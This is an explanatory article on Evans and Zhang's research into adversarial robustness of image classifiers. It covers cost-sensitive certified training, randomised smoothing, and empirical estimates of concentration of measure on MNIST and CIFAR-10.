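# David Evans and Xiao Zhang on cost-sensitive robustness and the intrinsic limits of robustness

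## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. David Evans is a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia. Xiao Zhang was his doctoral student from 2017 to 2022 and is now at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. In 2018 they asked which errors from adversarial examples a defence should prevent when some do more harm than others. From 2019 they asked whether the data themselves limit how robust any classifier can be. Saeed Mahloujifar, who completed a doctorate at Virginia, and Mohammad Mahmoody, whom the university lists as an associate professor, joined them for the 2019 paper on the second question.

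Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, although attacks on simpler classifiers are older. They searched for the small change to an image that most increased the network's prediction error, and found changes that were hardly perceptible. The same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

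*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) then introduced a method that takes much less computation. The attacker computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The attacker then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. A single step changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, classified an image that looked the same as before. In another test, a network of a different design mislabelled 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The problem is still being studied, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the observation that two pictures can look identical to a person while a network classifies them differently.

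In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial example" and says the field has no standard definition of it. Goodfellow defines it as any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, whether or not it resembles a clean input. Evans and Zhang's papers on robustness use a narrower definition, in which the altered input must stay within a stated distance of a natural one.

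### Perturbation budgets and distances

The largest change the attacker may make is the perturbation budget, written ε. It needs a distance to measure it by. To a classifier an image x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey picture and three (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour one, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Two distances between x and an altered image x′ matter here:

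- ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an ℓ∞ bound limits how much an attacker can change each pixel, but not how many pixels they can change. An ℓ2 bound limits the combined size of all the changes.

Most of the experiments use two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, which the classifier must label from 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing, according to Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.

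A common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once. If each one moves by the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 distance is about 1.74, well over the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that Zhang and Evans also use for CIFAR-10. That ℓ2 budget allows a shift of about 127 steps in a single value, or a little over 2 steps in every value.

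The size of a perturbation depends on the pixel scale as well as on ε. The GoogLeNet attack used ε = .007, which would be nearly two steps out of 255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1. GoogLeNet converts pixels to a different range, where .007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

As Zhang and Evans (2018) acknowledge in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, ℓp distances, the family that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2, "are not an adequate measure of perceptual similarity". They would like to require that an altered image be visually indistinguishable from a natural one, but human perception is hard to define rigorously, so they settle for the most popular alternative, ℓ∞.

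The mismatch runs in both directions. A slight rotation can change a great many pixel values by a lot and leave a picture that any person would call the same, and attackers can exploit such transformations too. Conversely, a change that counts as small can alter what the picture shows. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, reprint MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to which this has happened, some after an attacker corrupted 4.5% of the pixels and others within an ℓ2 distance of 6. (If the pixels are on the same scale, 6 is far looser than 0.5, so these images do not show that the usual budgets change true labels.)

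The restriction to small changes seems even stranger outside images. In the abstract of a talk, Evans points out that someone who writes a malicious program can often rewrite large parts of it without changing what it does, and concludes that the field needs a better definition of adversarial examples. Zhang and Evans offer a modest defence of the simple setting. They say that many researchers want to improve robustness there, and they hope the results will later carry over to more realistic problems.

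### Error region, risk and adversarial risk

Write c(x) for the true label of an input x and f(x) for the classifier's answer. The error region E is the set of all inputs on which the two differ. Risk, or clean error, is the probability that an unaltered input falls in E. Adversarial risk is the probability that an input lies within ε of E, so that an attacker with that budget can push it in:

Risk(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ c(x) ]

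AdvRisk(f, ε) = Pr[ some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

Robustness is one minus adversarial risk. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe risk and adversarial risk geometrically. Risk is the probability that an input falls in the error region, and adversarial risk is the probability that it falls within ε of that region. When ε is zero, the two risks are equal.

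For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is A below 0.5 and B above it. A classifier switches from A to B at 0.52. Its error region runs from 0.50 to 0.52, so its risk is 2%. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move any input between 0.45 and 0.57 into that region, so adversarial risk is 12% and robustness is 88%.

The formula depends only on whether a harmful x′ exists. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, note that finding it might be computationally infeasible. Adversarial risk therefore describes the worst an attacker with unlimited computing power could do, and real attackers may do less harm.

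### Two definitions of a successful attack

The formula above compares the classifier's answer on x′ with the true label of x′ itself. Call this the error-region definition. Much of the experimental literature compares the answer with the true label of the original input instead, so that the attack succeeds when f(x′) ≠ c(x). The 2018 paper by Zhang and Evans uses this original-label definition. Their later work on limits uses the error region. (Diochnos and colleagues identify a third variant, which compares the answer on x′ with the classifier's own answer on x and ignores true labels altogether.)

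If no change within the budget can alter the true label, then c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ the attacker can reach, and the two conditions are equivalent. Zhang and Evans (2021) state the equivalence with this proviso in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*.

The two definitions of adversarial risk can disagree when a perturbation changes an input's true label. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label is A below 0.5 and B above it, and an attacker can move an input by up to 0.05. A classifier that switches from A to B at exactly 0.5 is never wrong, so its error region is empty and its adversarial risk under the error-region definition is zero. Under the original-label definition, an attacker who moves an input from 0.48 to 0.51 succeeds because the classifier's answer changes from A to B, even though B is correct for 0.51. The attacker can do the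 same to any input between 0.45 and 0.55, so this perfect classifier has an adversarial risk of 10%. Suggala and colleagues make the same objection using two nearby points with different true labels. Any classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer over a short distance, and the usual definition counts that change as a successful attack. They attribute a supposed trade-off between accuracy and robustness to this problem, and prove that the trade-off disappears under their corrected definition, which requires the attacker to leave the true label unchanged.

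The error can also go the other way. Diochnos and colleagues analyze rules of the form "answer yes if all the bits on this list are 1", applied to random strings of bits. Suppose the true rule lists 10 bits and the learned rule lists 100, including those 10. To change the learned rule's answer from no to yes, an attacker must flip every listed bit that is 0, about 50 on average. The learned rule therefore looks very robust under the original-label definition. But the attacker needs at most 11 flips to produce a string on which the learned rule is wrong. Setting the 10 bits in the true rule to 1 changes the true answer to yes, while the learned rule still answers no. Only the error-region definition counts this failure to react to a real change as an error.

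On these grounds, Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, and their argument is convincing in theory. The definition is harder to use in experiments. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) chooses the original-label definition because nobody has labelled the altered inputs, so there is usually no c(x′) to compare with. Published robustness scores for image classifiers therefore use the original labels. Comparing such a score with a theoretical limit assumes that a change of 8 steps out of 255 does not alter what a picture shows, which is plausible for most photographs but less so for those that people already find hard to label.

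A perfect classifier has no error region, so its adversarial risk is zero whatever the data look like and however large the budget ε. The true labelling c is such a classifier, so no property of the data alone can rule out a robust one. Any proof that robustness is impossible has to assume some clean error, so the limits that Evans, Zhang and their colleagues estimate apply to classifiers whose risk is at least some small α, which they set near the best error rates that current methods reach. The assumption is mild in practice, since no trained image classifier is perfect, but a limit for α = 5% does not apply to a future classifier that errs 1% of the time.

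### Tests and proofs

One way to measure robustness is to attack the classifier and count how often the attack fails, but a better attack may succeed more often. Defensive distillation is the standard example. Its designers trained a network with smoothed output probabilities, then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities. This reduced the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later wrote three new attacks, one each for ℓ2 distance, ℓ∞ distance and the number of altered pixels, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks.

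Most defences proposed after 2013 also failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. In 2021, Zhang and Evans counted adversarial training among the few methods without proven guarantees that had not been broken, though the robustness it gave CIFAR-10 classifiers was still far from satisfactory. In adversarial training, the network learns from altered inputs that an attack generates during training.

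The alternative is to prove that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's correct answer on a given input, in which case the classifier is certifiably robust on that input. A network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest, so the proof must show that the right class outscores every other class under all permitted changes. Computing the smallest margin between the right class and a wrong one exactly is intractable for all but small networks, so certification methods compute a lower bound on it instead. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, the input is safe against every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. If the bound is negative for any wrong class, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

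An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, and a proof gives a lower bound. If an attack breaks 300 of 1,000 test images and a proof covers 550, robustness on those 1,000 images, by the original-label definition, is between 55% and 70%. The proof holds only for one distance and one budget, so it does not cover a slightly larger change or a small rotation.

After many defences were broken, researchers went in two directions. Some turned to certification, which Zhang and Evans presented in 2018 as a way to end the arms race between attackers and defenders. They added a cost matrix, a table of how much harm each change of class would do. Others began to suspect that changing the method would not be enough and asked, as Zhang puts it in the blog post *ICLR 2022*, "Does there even exist a robust classifier?" Theorists had already shown that for some idealised data distributions, no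 classifier with a fixed amount of clean error can be robust, because almost every input lies close to any error region of that size. No one knew whether real images behave like those distributions. If they do, better training cannot make an imperfect classifier robust. Otherwise, the failures of the defences need some other explanation.

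## Cost-sensitive robustness: weighting attacks by the harm they do

Zhang and Evans note that researchers usually train robust classifiers by penalising every change of class equally, although attackers gain from only some changes. A malware author wants a detector to classify malware as harmless, and has little use for the reverse. A network of a given size has limited capacity, so they argue that equal treatment uses much of it to prevent changes that no attacker wants. They conclude that training should concentrate on the changes that do harm, and that robustness scores should weight changes by that harm.

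They also cite one of the proofs that an imperfect classifier cannot be robust overall on certain kinds of data. The narrower goal of preventing costly mistakes may face the same limit, because those mistakes may be common enough for the proof to apply to them. It helps only if training can make them much rarer than mistakes in general. Zhang's doctoral dissertation, *From Characterizing Intrinsic Robustness to Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, later called more broadly for rethinking the goal of robustness as a possible way around such limits.

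Machine learning researchers had already studied unequal costs in settings without attackers, where the standard example is a doctor who mistakes a cancer for a harmless growth. The few earlier methods that considered an attacker used simple classifiers and offered no proofs. Others had similar ideas for neural networks at about the same time. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) adds an "attack sensitive matrix" to the training loss to make the most costly attacks harder. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) took networks already trained for robustness and applied the costs in a final processing step. They also built an attack that uses the costs, which sometimes did better than attacks aimed at a single target class.

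### A provable bound on the margin

The cost matrix C has a row for each true class (the seed) and a column for each class an attacker might aim for (the target). The entry C(j, j′) is the harm to whoever runs the classifier when an attacker alters an input of class j so that the classifier labels it j′. An entry of zero means the change does not matter. With ten classes, there are 90 possible changes from one class to another.

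To prove that an image is safe from a costly change, Zhang and Evans use a method that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018. Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum ẑ of its inputs and outputs z = max(ẑ, 0). The method first works out a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for ẑ over all the changes an attacker may make. If ẑ can be either negative or positive, the output has a kink at zero, and the kinks are what make the network's exact worst case so hard to compute. Wong and Kolter replace the kinked line with the triangle around it:

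z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

Suppose ℓ = −1 and u = 3. When ẑ is 1, the real neuron outputs 1, while the triangle allows anything from 1 to 1.5. The relaxed network can therefore produce every output of the real network and others too, so its smallest margin between the true class and a target class is never larger than the real network's. Finding this minimum is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and a standard technique called duality quickly gives a lower bound J on it.

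Ordinary certification checks the bound for every wrong class. An image is certified cost-sensitive robust when J is at least zero for every target class that carries a cost. An attacker may still be able to get the same image misclassified as a class that carries no cost.

### Cost-sensitive robust error and robust cost

When every entry in the matrix is 0 or 1, Zhang and Evans use the cost-sensitive robust error, which is the share of images without a certificate among those whose class has at least one costly target. For graded costs, they use the robust cost. For each image, they add up the costs of all targets for which J is negative, then average these totals over the same group of images.

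One of their matrices, "small-large", loosely models a forger who gains by making a digit on a cheque look larger. It gives a change from i to j a weight of (i − j)² if j is greater than i, and zero otherwise. An image of a 4 that has a certificate against 5, 7 and 8 but not against 6 or 9 adds 4 + 25 = 29 to the total.

The forger can make that image pass for only one digit at a time, so the worst single attack on it has a cost of 25. Even that attack may not exist, because J is only a bound. The robust cost is therefore a pessimistic penalty rather than a forecast of losses.

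### The training loss

Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the usual loss on unaltered images. The second, with a weight λ (α in the original paper), is

λ Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) Σ log(1 + Σ C(j, j′) · exp(−J))

where the middle sum runs over the Nⱼ training images of class j and the inner one over the costly targets j′. Averaging within each class stops common classes from outweighing rare ones. For an image with a single costly target, the logarithm takes these values:

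| Cost C | J = −3 | J = 0 | J = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 4.40 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 6.22 | 3.26 | 0.81 |

The penalty falls as the proven margin J grows, but at a cost C of 25 it is still substantial when J = 3, even though the image is already certified. Because C · exp(−J) equals exp(ln C − J), a cost of 25 has the same effect as subtracting ln 25, about 3.2, from the margin. A higher cost therefore requires a wider margin to bring the penalty down to the same level.

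Costs also set priorities among the possible errors on a single image. If an image of a 4 has J = 0 against both 6 and 9, widening the margin against 9 reduces the loss 6.25 times as fast as widening the margin against 6. Changes of class with zero cost add nothing to the second term.

### Results on digits and small photographs

For MNIST, Zhang and Evans used a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and a budget of ε = 0.2 in ℓ∞ distance, a fifth of the pixel range. Their baseline, the same network trained with Wong and Kolter's original method, had a clean error of 3.39%, and 13.80% of test images lacked a certificate against at least one change of class. Some changes were much easier to rule out than others. Only 0.26% of 1s lacked a certificate against being misclassified as 9s, but 10% of 9s lacked one against being misclassified as 4s.

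For CIFAR-10, the budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. For each task, Zhang and Evans chose the λ that gave the lowest cost-sensitive error while keeping clean error below 4% on MNIST or 35% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the cost-sensitive robust error for some of the tasks.

| Costly changes | Number out of 90 | Baseline | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 into 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
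| MNIST: any other digit into 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST: 8 into any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: the baseline's ten weakest changes | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| MNIST: ten random changes | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% |
| MNIST: odd digits into any other digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: frog into bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10: dog into any other class | 9 | 57.20% | 28.90% |
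| CIFAR-10: animals into vehicles | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% |

Both networks are tested on the same costly changes in each row, so the gains do not come from an easier test. With 1 as the costly target, the number of images without a certificate, out of 8,865, fell from 198 to 12. With graded costs, the robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947 on the small-large task and from 3.344 to 1.549 on the reverse task.

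Cost-sensitive training tends to help most when the cost matrix is sparse, meaning that few changes carry a cost. If the only costly change is from 4 to 9, training can protect against it by making 4s easier to change into the other eight digits. When half of all changes carry a cost, training has fewer harmless changes to allow, and widening one margin may narrow another. The benefit also depends on which changes are costly, because some pairs of digits look alike. The error fell by 94% for the nine changes into 1, by 56% for ten random changes and by 37% for the ten on which the baseline was weakest.

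Clean error barely changed on MNIST and fell on every CIFAR-10 task, from 31.80% to as little as 24.80%. The cost matrix may not explain all of this drop, because the new loss also has a separate term for unaltered images and an adjustable λ, which the baseline's loss lacks. Zhang and Evans do not report training with the new loss and every cost set to 1, which would have separated the two effects.

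Zhang and Evans show that a cost matrix is not enough without robust training. On a variant of the small-large task, an existing cost-sensitive method designed for settings without an attacker reduced the average cost of ordinary mistakes from 0.054 to 0.016. But the resulting network's robust cost was 85.197, the same as an ordinary network's and the highest possible with that matrix, so neither network had any certificates against costly changes. Robust training with equal costs reduced the robust cost to 1.982, and cost-sensitive robust training reduced it to 0.915.

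### Randomised smoothing and larger networks

Zhang and Evans describe MNIST and CIFAR-10 as toy datasets with no obvious real costs, and say that their technique works only on toy models. In the worst case, the computation needed for the bound grows with the square of the network's size.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the bound with one that suits large networks. Zhang is one of the four authors. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the frequencies cannot change much. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the top class has frequency p_A and the runner-up p_B, then no attack can change the answer within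 an ℓ2 distance of

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. This distance is the certified radius.

For a correctly classified input, the cost-sensitive certified radius uses the same formula as the standard one, but p_B becomes the frequency of the most common *costly* class. The costly classes are a subset of the wrong ones, so this frequency cannot exceed the runner-up's, and the cost-sensitive radius is never smaller than the standard one.

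Suppose a classifier sees copies of a cat picture with added noise of σ = 0.5, and labels 70% of them cat, 25% dog and 1% truck. The standard radius is 0.30, so the picture fails at a budget of 0.5. If only the change from cat to truck carries a cost, the cost-sensitive radius is 0.71 and the picture passes.

Nobody can compute the exact frequencies, so the program estimates them conservatively from samples, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence instead of with certainty. The usual procedure assumes that every copy outside the top class belongs to one rival class. Xin and colleagues also estimate each costly class separately and keep the larger radius. Their training method, Margin-CS, directly increases the cost-sensitive radius.

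In a comparison on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and only cat-to-dog attacks counted, Margin-CS certified 93.5% of cats and the 2019 method 92.4%. The main difference was accuracy over all classes, which was 80.9% for Margin-CS and 61.2% for the 2019 method. With costs of 1, 1 and 10 for turning a cat into a bird, a deer or a dog, the robust cost was 2.39 for Margin-CS and 2.78 for the 2019 method, with nearly equal accuracy. The 2019 bound thus works well on small images but cannot handle the larger datasets used by Xin and colleagues, who grant that its framework may give slightly tighter guarantees.

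One of those is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When mistakes on street signs carried the cost, Margin-CS certified 84% of street-sign images, compared with 70% for the best method that ignored costs. Its overall accuracy, though, was several points below the highest among the methods that ignored costs. For traffic lights, Margin-CS certified 76%, slightly less than the 78% certified by a simpler method that only gives costly images more weight in training.

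The most realistic test used HAM10k, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. It weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the reverse error. Margin-CS reached a certified cost-sensitive robustness of 34.4% at a budget of 0.5, compared with 21.7% for the next best method. This score closely follows recall, the share of malignant lesions that a classifier detects, so it seems to cover only malignant lesions.

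Margin-CS was the best of the methods tested, but its recall was only 41.3%. It missed almost six in ten malignant lesions even without an attacker, so no clinic could rely on it. An ordinary classifier detected 39.3% of the malignant lesions, but only 3.4% of the images it flagged were malignant, compared with 52% for Margin-CS. The overall accuracy of Margin-CS, 83.2%, is a poor measure of its performance because about 83% of the images are benign. One rival method scored 83.1% while detecting fewer than 1% of the malignant lesions.

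### What happens to the changes without a cost

The loss does not directly protect against errors that the cost matrix leaves out, and the CIFAR-10 results of Xin and colleagues show how much more common these errors can become. With cats as the only costly seed class, Margin-CS had a clean error of 11.1% on cats, compared with 40.1% for a smoothing method that treats all classes alike. However, the share of unaltered dogs classified as cats was 44.3% with Margin-CS, up from 13.6%. Other errors on dogs became rarer, but the total error on dogs still rose from 31.0% to 53.5%. The classifier evidently protected cats partly by labelling more images as cats.

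Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because the matrix assigns no cost to mistakes on dogs, and they suggest more balanced training as future work. Other researchers treat unequal protection as a defect. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) aims to reduce these differences, and *GF-Score* (2026) evaluates certified robustness class by class with fairness guarantees. In a malware detector, blocking a harmless program is the equivalent of classifying a dog as a cat.

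### Who sets the costs

In an early abstract on their project page, Zhang and Evans object to the assumption that all class changes "provide equal value for adversaries". In the published paper, they define cost as harm to whoever deploys the model. That harm can differ from the value to an attacker, because blocking a harmless program hurts its user even if no attacker profits. Zhang and Evans acknowledge this, and say that the costs of ordinary mistakes and of attacks are unlikely to match in real security applications.

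Attackers may also want the reverse error, where a detector classifies a normal message as malicious. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) tests both this attack and attacks that hide malicious messages on detectors that monitor a vehicle's internal network. A cost matrix can include both errors. But a two-class detector can make only two kinds of error, and if both carry a cost, training can no longer ignore one to improve robustness against the other. The advantage of a sparse matrix is then lost, although the ratio between the costs can still guide training.

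The same choice arises for detectors that come with proofs. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), some are guaranteed to flag only adversarial inputs, but miss some attacks. Others refuse every adversarial example within the budget, but also refuse some clean inputs. Which is better depends on which error does more harm.

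In practice, researchers pick the weights by hand. *SA-DRL* (2026), on ransomware detection, sets the penalty for a missed attack at four times that for a false alarm, and cites an intrusion detector that uses ten to one. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) scores confusions between traffic signs as 0, 1 or 2. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 30 scores 1, and reading it as 50 scores 2. The work grows quickly with the number of classes, and 43 signs require 1,806 judgments. Few of the scores for speed limits are zero, so this realistic matrix is much denser than the ones that showed the largest gains in 2019.

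A measure of how different two classes are could supply the weights automatically. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) weights perturbations by the distance between classes, so that confusing an English foxhound with a fire truck counts for more than confusing it with an Irish wolfhound. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026) argues against distance-based penalties in medicine because they are usually symmetric, so a missed cancer counts the same as a false alarm even though it is far worse.

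## Concentration of measure: whether the data rule out a robust classifier

A cost matrix helps a defender choose which errors to prevent, but how many errors any defence could prevent depends partly on the data. The impossibility proofs for idealised distributions rely on a property called concentration of measure, and Evans, Zhang and their colleagues set out to measure it in real image datasets.

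### Expansion and intrinsic robustness

The ε-expansion of a set E, written E_ε, is the set of all inputs within distance ε of E. If E is a classifier's error region, adversarial risk is the probability of E_ε, written μ(E_ε).

Some sets grow less than others of the same size. In the earlier example, inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error region ran from 0.50 to 0.52, and a budget of 0.05 expanded it from 2% to 12%. If the errors lay between 0 and 0.02 instead, the region could grow in only one direction, and adversarial risk would be 7%, the lowest possible with this budget for a region that covers 2% of these inputs.

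The concentration function h gives this minimum for any distribution:

h(α, ε) = the smallest μ(E_ε) among all sets E with μ(E) ≥ α

In the example, h(0.02, 0.05) = 0.07. (Strictly, h is an infimum, because the minimum may be approached without any set reaching it.)

In their 2019 paper, Mahloujifar and colleagues define intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness that any classifier in a given family can reach. Their family is all classifiers with clean error of at least α. Each one's error region has probability at least α, so its adversarial risk is at least h(α, ε). Conversely, every set with probability at least α is the error region of a classifier that gives the true label outside the set and a wrong label inside it. The family's intrinsic robustness is therefore exactly 1 − h(α, ε).

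### The Gaussian case

For most distributions nobody has a formula for h. One exception is the standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from the standard bell curve. With ℓ2 distance,

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a single draw falls below z. The set that grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. A half-space with probability 5% contains the points that lie below −1.645 in some direction, and a budget of ε moves the cut to −1.645 + ε. The expanded set covers 26% of inputs at ε = 1, half of them at ε = 1.645, and 95% at ε = 3.29.

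These figures are the same in any number of dimensions, but typical inputs get longer as dimensions are added. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, a typical input has a length of about √3072, or 55, and 3.29 is 6% of that. In 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 3.29 is less than 1% of the typical length. If images followed this distribution, almost every image would be close, relative to its length, to one that a classifier with 5% clean error misclassifies.

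### The impossibility theorems

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found this effect on an artificial task. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from, in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but an attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

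They proved that for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. To double that limit, the classifier would have to make fewer than two errors in a million.

The bound does not apply to a perfect classifier, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one, using a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. Trained on 50 million points, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. Trained on one million, the same design made no mistakes on 20 million random points but still had adversarial examples.

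Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to every concentrated distribution. Suppose that expanding any set that covers at least half the inputs by a distance b makes it cover more than 99% of them, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. Their proof has two steps:

1. Suppose an attacker with budget b could cause errors on at most half the inputs. The remaining inputs, at least half of the total, would all be more than b away from any error. But expanding this set by b covers more than 99% of inputs, so it must overlap the error region, which is a contradiction. The attacker can therefore cause errors on more than half the inputs.
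2. Those inputs are themselves a set that covers more than half. Expanding it by b again covers more than 99%, so an attacker with budget 2b can cause errors on almost every input.

Many standard distributions are concentrated. If an input consists of n independent features and the attacker may replace b of them, a classifier with clean error α has an adversarial risk of at least 1 − exp(−b²/n)/α. With 10,000 features and a clean error of 1%, an attacker can cause errors on 99% of inputs by replacing 304 features, about 3% of the total.

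The values in a photograph are far from independent, since neighbouring pixels usually look alike. The theorem of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody limits robustness on images only if real images are concentrated, a question they left open.

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem with the original-label definition, so it applies even to perfect classifiers. The theorem assumes that no class is too densely packed into a small part of the space. Its guarantee is strong for ℓ2 distance but weak for ℓ∞. They conclude that the data distribution, more than the number of dimensions, makes classifiers vulnerable.

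### Measuring concentration from samples

Nobody knows the distribution that real images come from, so in 2019 Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated the probability of a set of images by the share of sampled images in it. They searched only sets with simple shapes, because it is impossible to check every possible set. For ℓ2 distance, these were unions of T balls. For ℓ∞ distance, each set was everything outside T boxes, or hyperrectangles, in which each pixel value lies within a fixed range.

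Using simple shapes limits overfitting, because a complicated set can wind between the sampled images so that its expansion contains few of them but many new ones. The expansion has to be simple too. Balls and boxes meet this condition, because a ball expanded by ε is a larger ball, and expanding the region outside a box gives the region outside a smaller box. The team also tried sets defined by neural networks and found a large gap between the results on sampled images and on new ones.

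They proved that the estimate converges to the true h as T grows, if the sample contains at least T⁴ images and h is continuous at the chosen α. A larger T allows a closer fit to the best possible set, and the larger sample limits overfitting. However, the theorem describes only the limit and assumes that the search finds the best set of each kind, while the search used in practice is heuristic and may miss it.

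The ℓ∞ search tries to place the errors among unusual images. An error region beside a dense cluster would soon take in the whole cluster as it expanded, so the algorithm puts boxes around the clusters and treats everything well outside them as errors:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in dense areas come first.
2. Take the densest fraction q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.
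3. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box centred on the cluster's midpoint.
4. Enlarge every box by ε on each side. Everything outside the enlarged boxes is the candidate error region, and its expansion cannot reach inside the original boxes.
5. If the error region contains at least a share α of the images, try a larger q. Otherwise, try a smaller one. This binary search repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has narrowed q down to within 0.005.

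On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, α = 5% and 40 boxes, the resulting region covered 5.94% of test images and its expansion covered 18.13%. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier with about 6% clean error and about 82% robustness.

The team compared their results with the adversarially trained classifiers that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018. The CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean error of 12.70%, so the team repeated the search with α at that level. They did the same for MNIST. For ℓ2 distance, they compared their region with an MNIST classifier by Lukas Schott and colleagues.

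| Dataset and budget | Classifier: clean error | Classifier: adversarial risk | Region found | Region after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 (Madry) | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 (Madry) | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 (Schott) | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration leaves at least 24 percentage points of the classifier's adversarial risk unexplained. The gap may be larger, because the 52.96% comes from attacks rather than a proof. On MNIST with ℓ∞ distance the two figures are close, and Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that Madry's classifier was near the intrinsic limit.

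### Which way the bound runs

The conclusion about MNIST does not follow from the search. Finding a region shows that h is no larger than the probability of that region's expansion, so concentration allows robustness of at least one minus that probability. Proving an upper limit on robustness requires showing that no other region expands less, and a search over a few kinds of shape cannot show that. A table caption in the 2019 paper describes the figures as "an estimated lower bound of adversarial risk for existing classifiers". That description is correct only if the search found the best region. On MNIST, either the classifier was near the limit or the search had missed better regions.

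The earlier method, which used boxes and balls, had missed better regions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) used half-spaces instead. A half-space contains every input x for which w·x + b ≤ 0, where w is a list of weights, one for each pixel value, and b sets the position of the boundary. One example is the set of all images darker than a certain average brightness.

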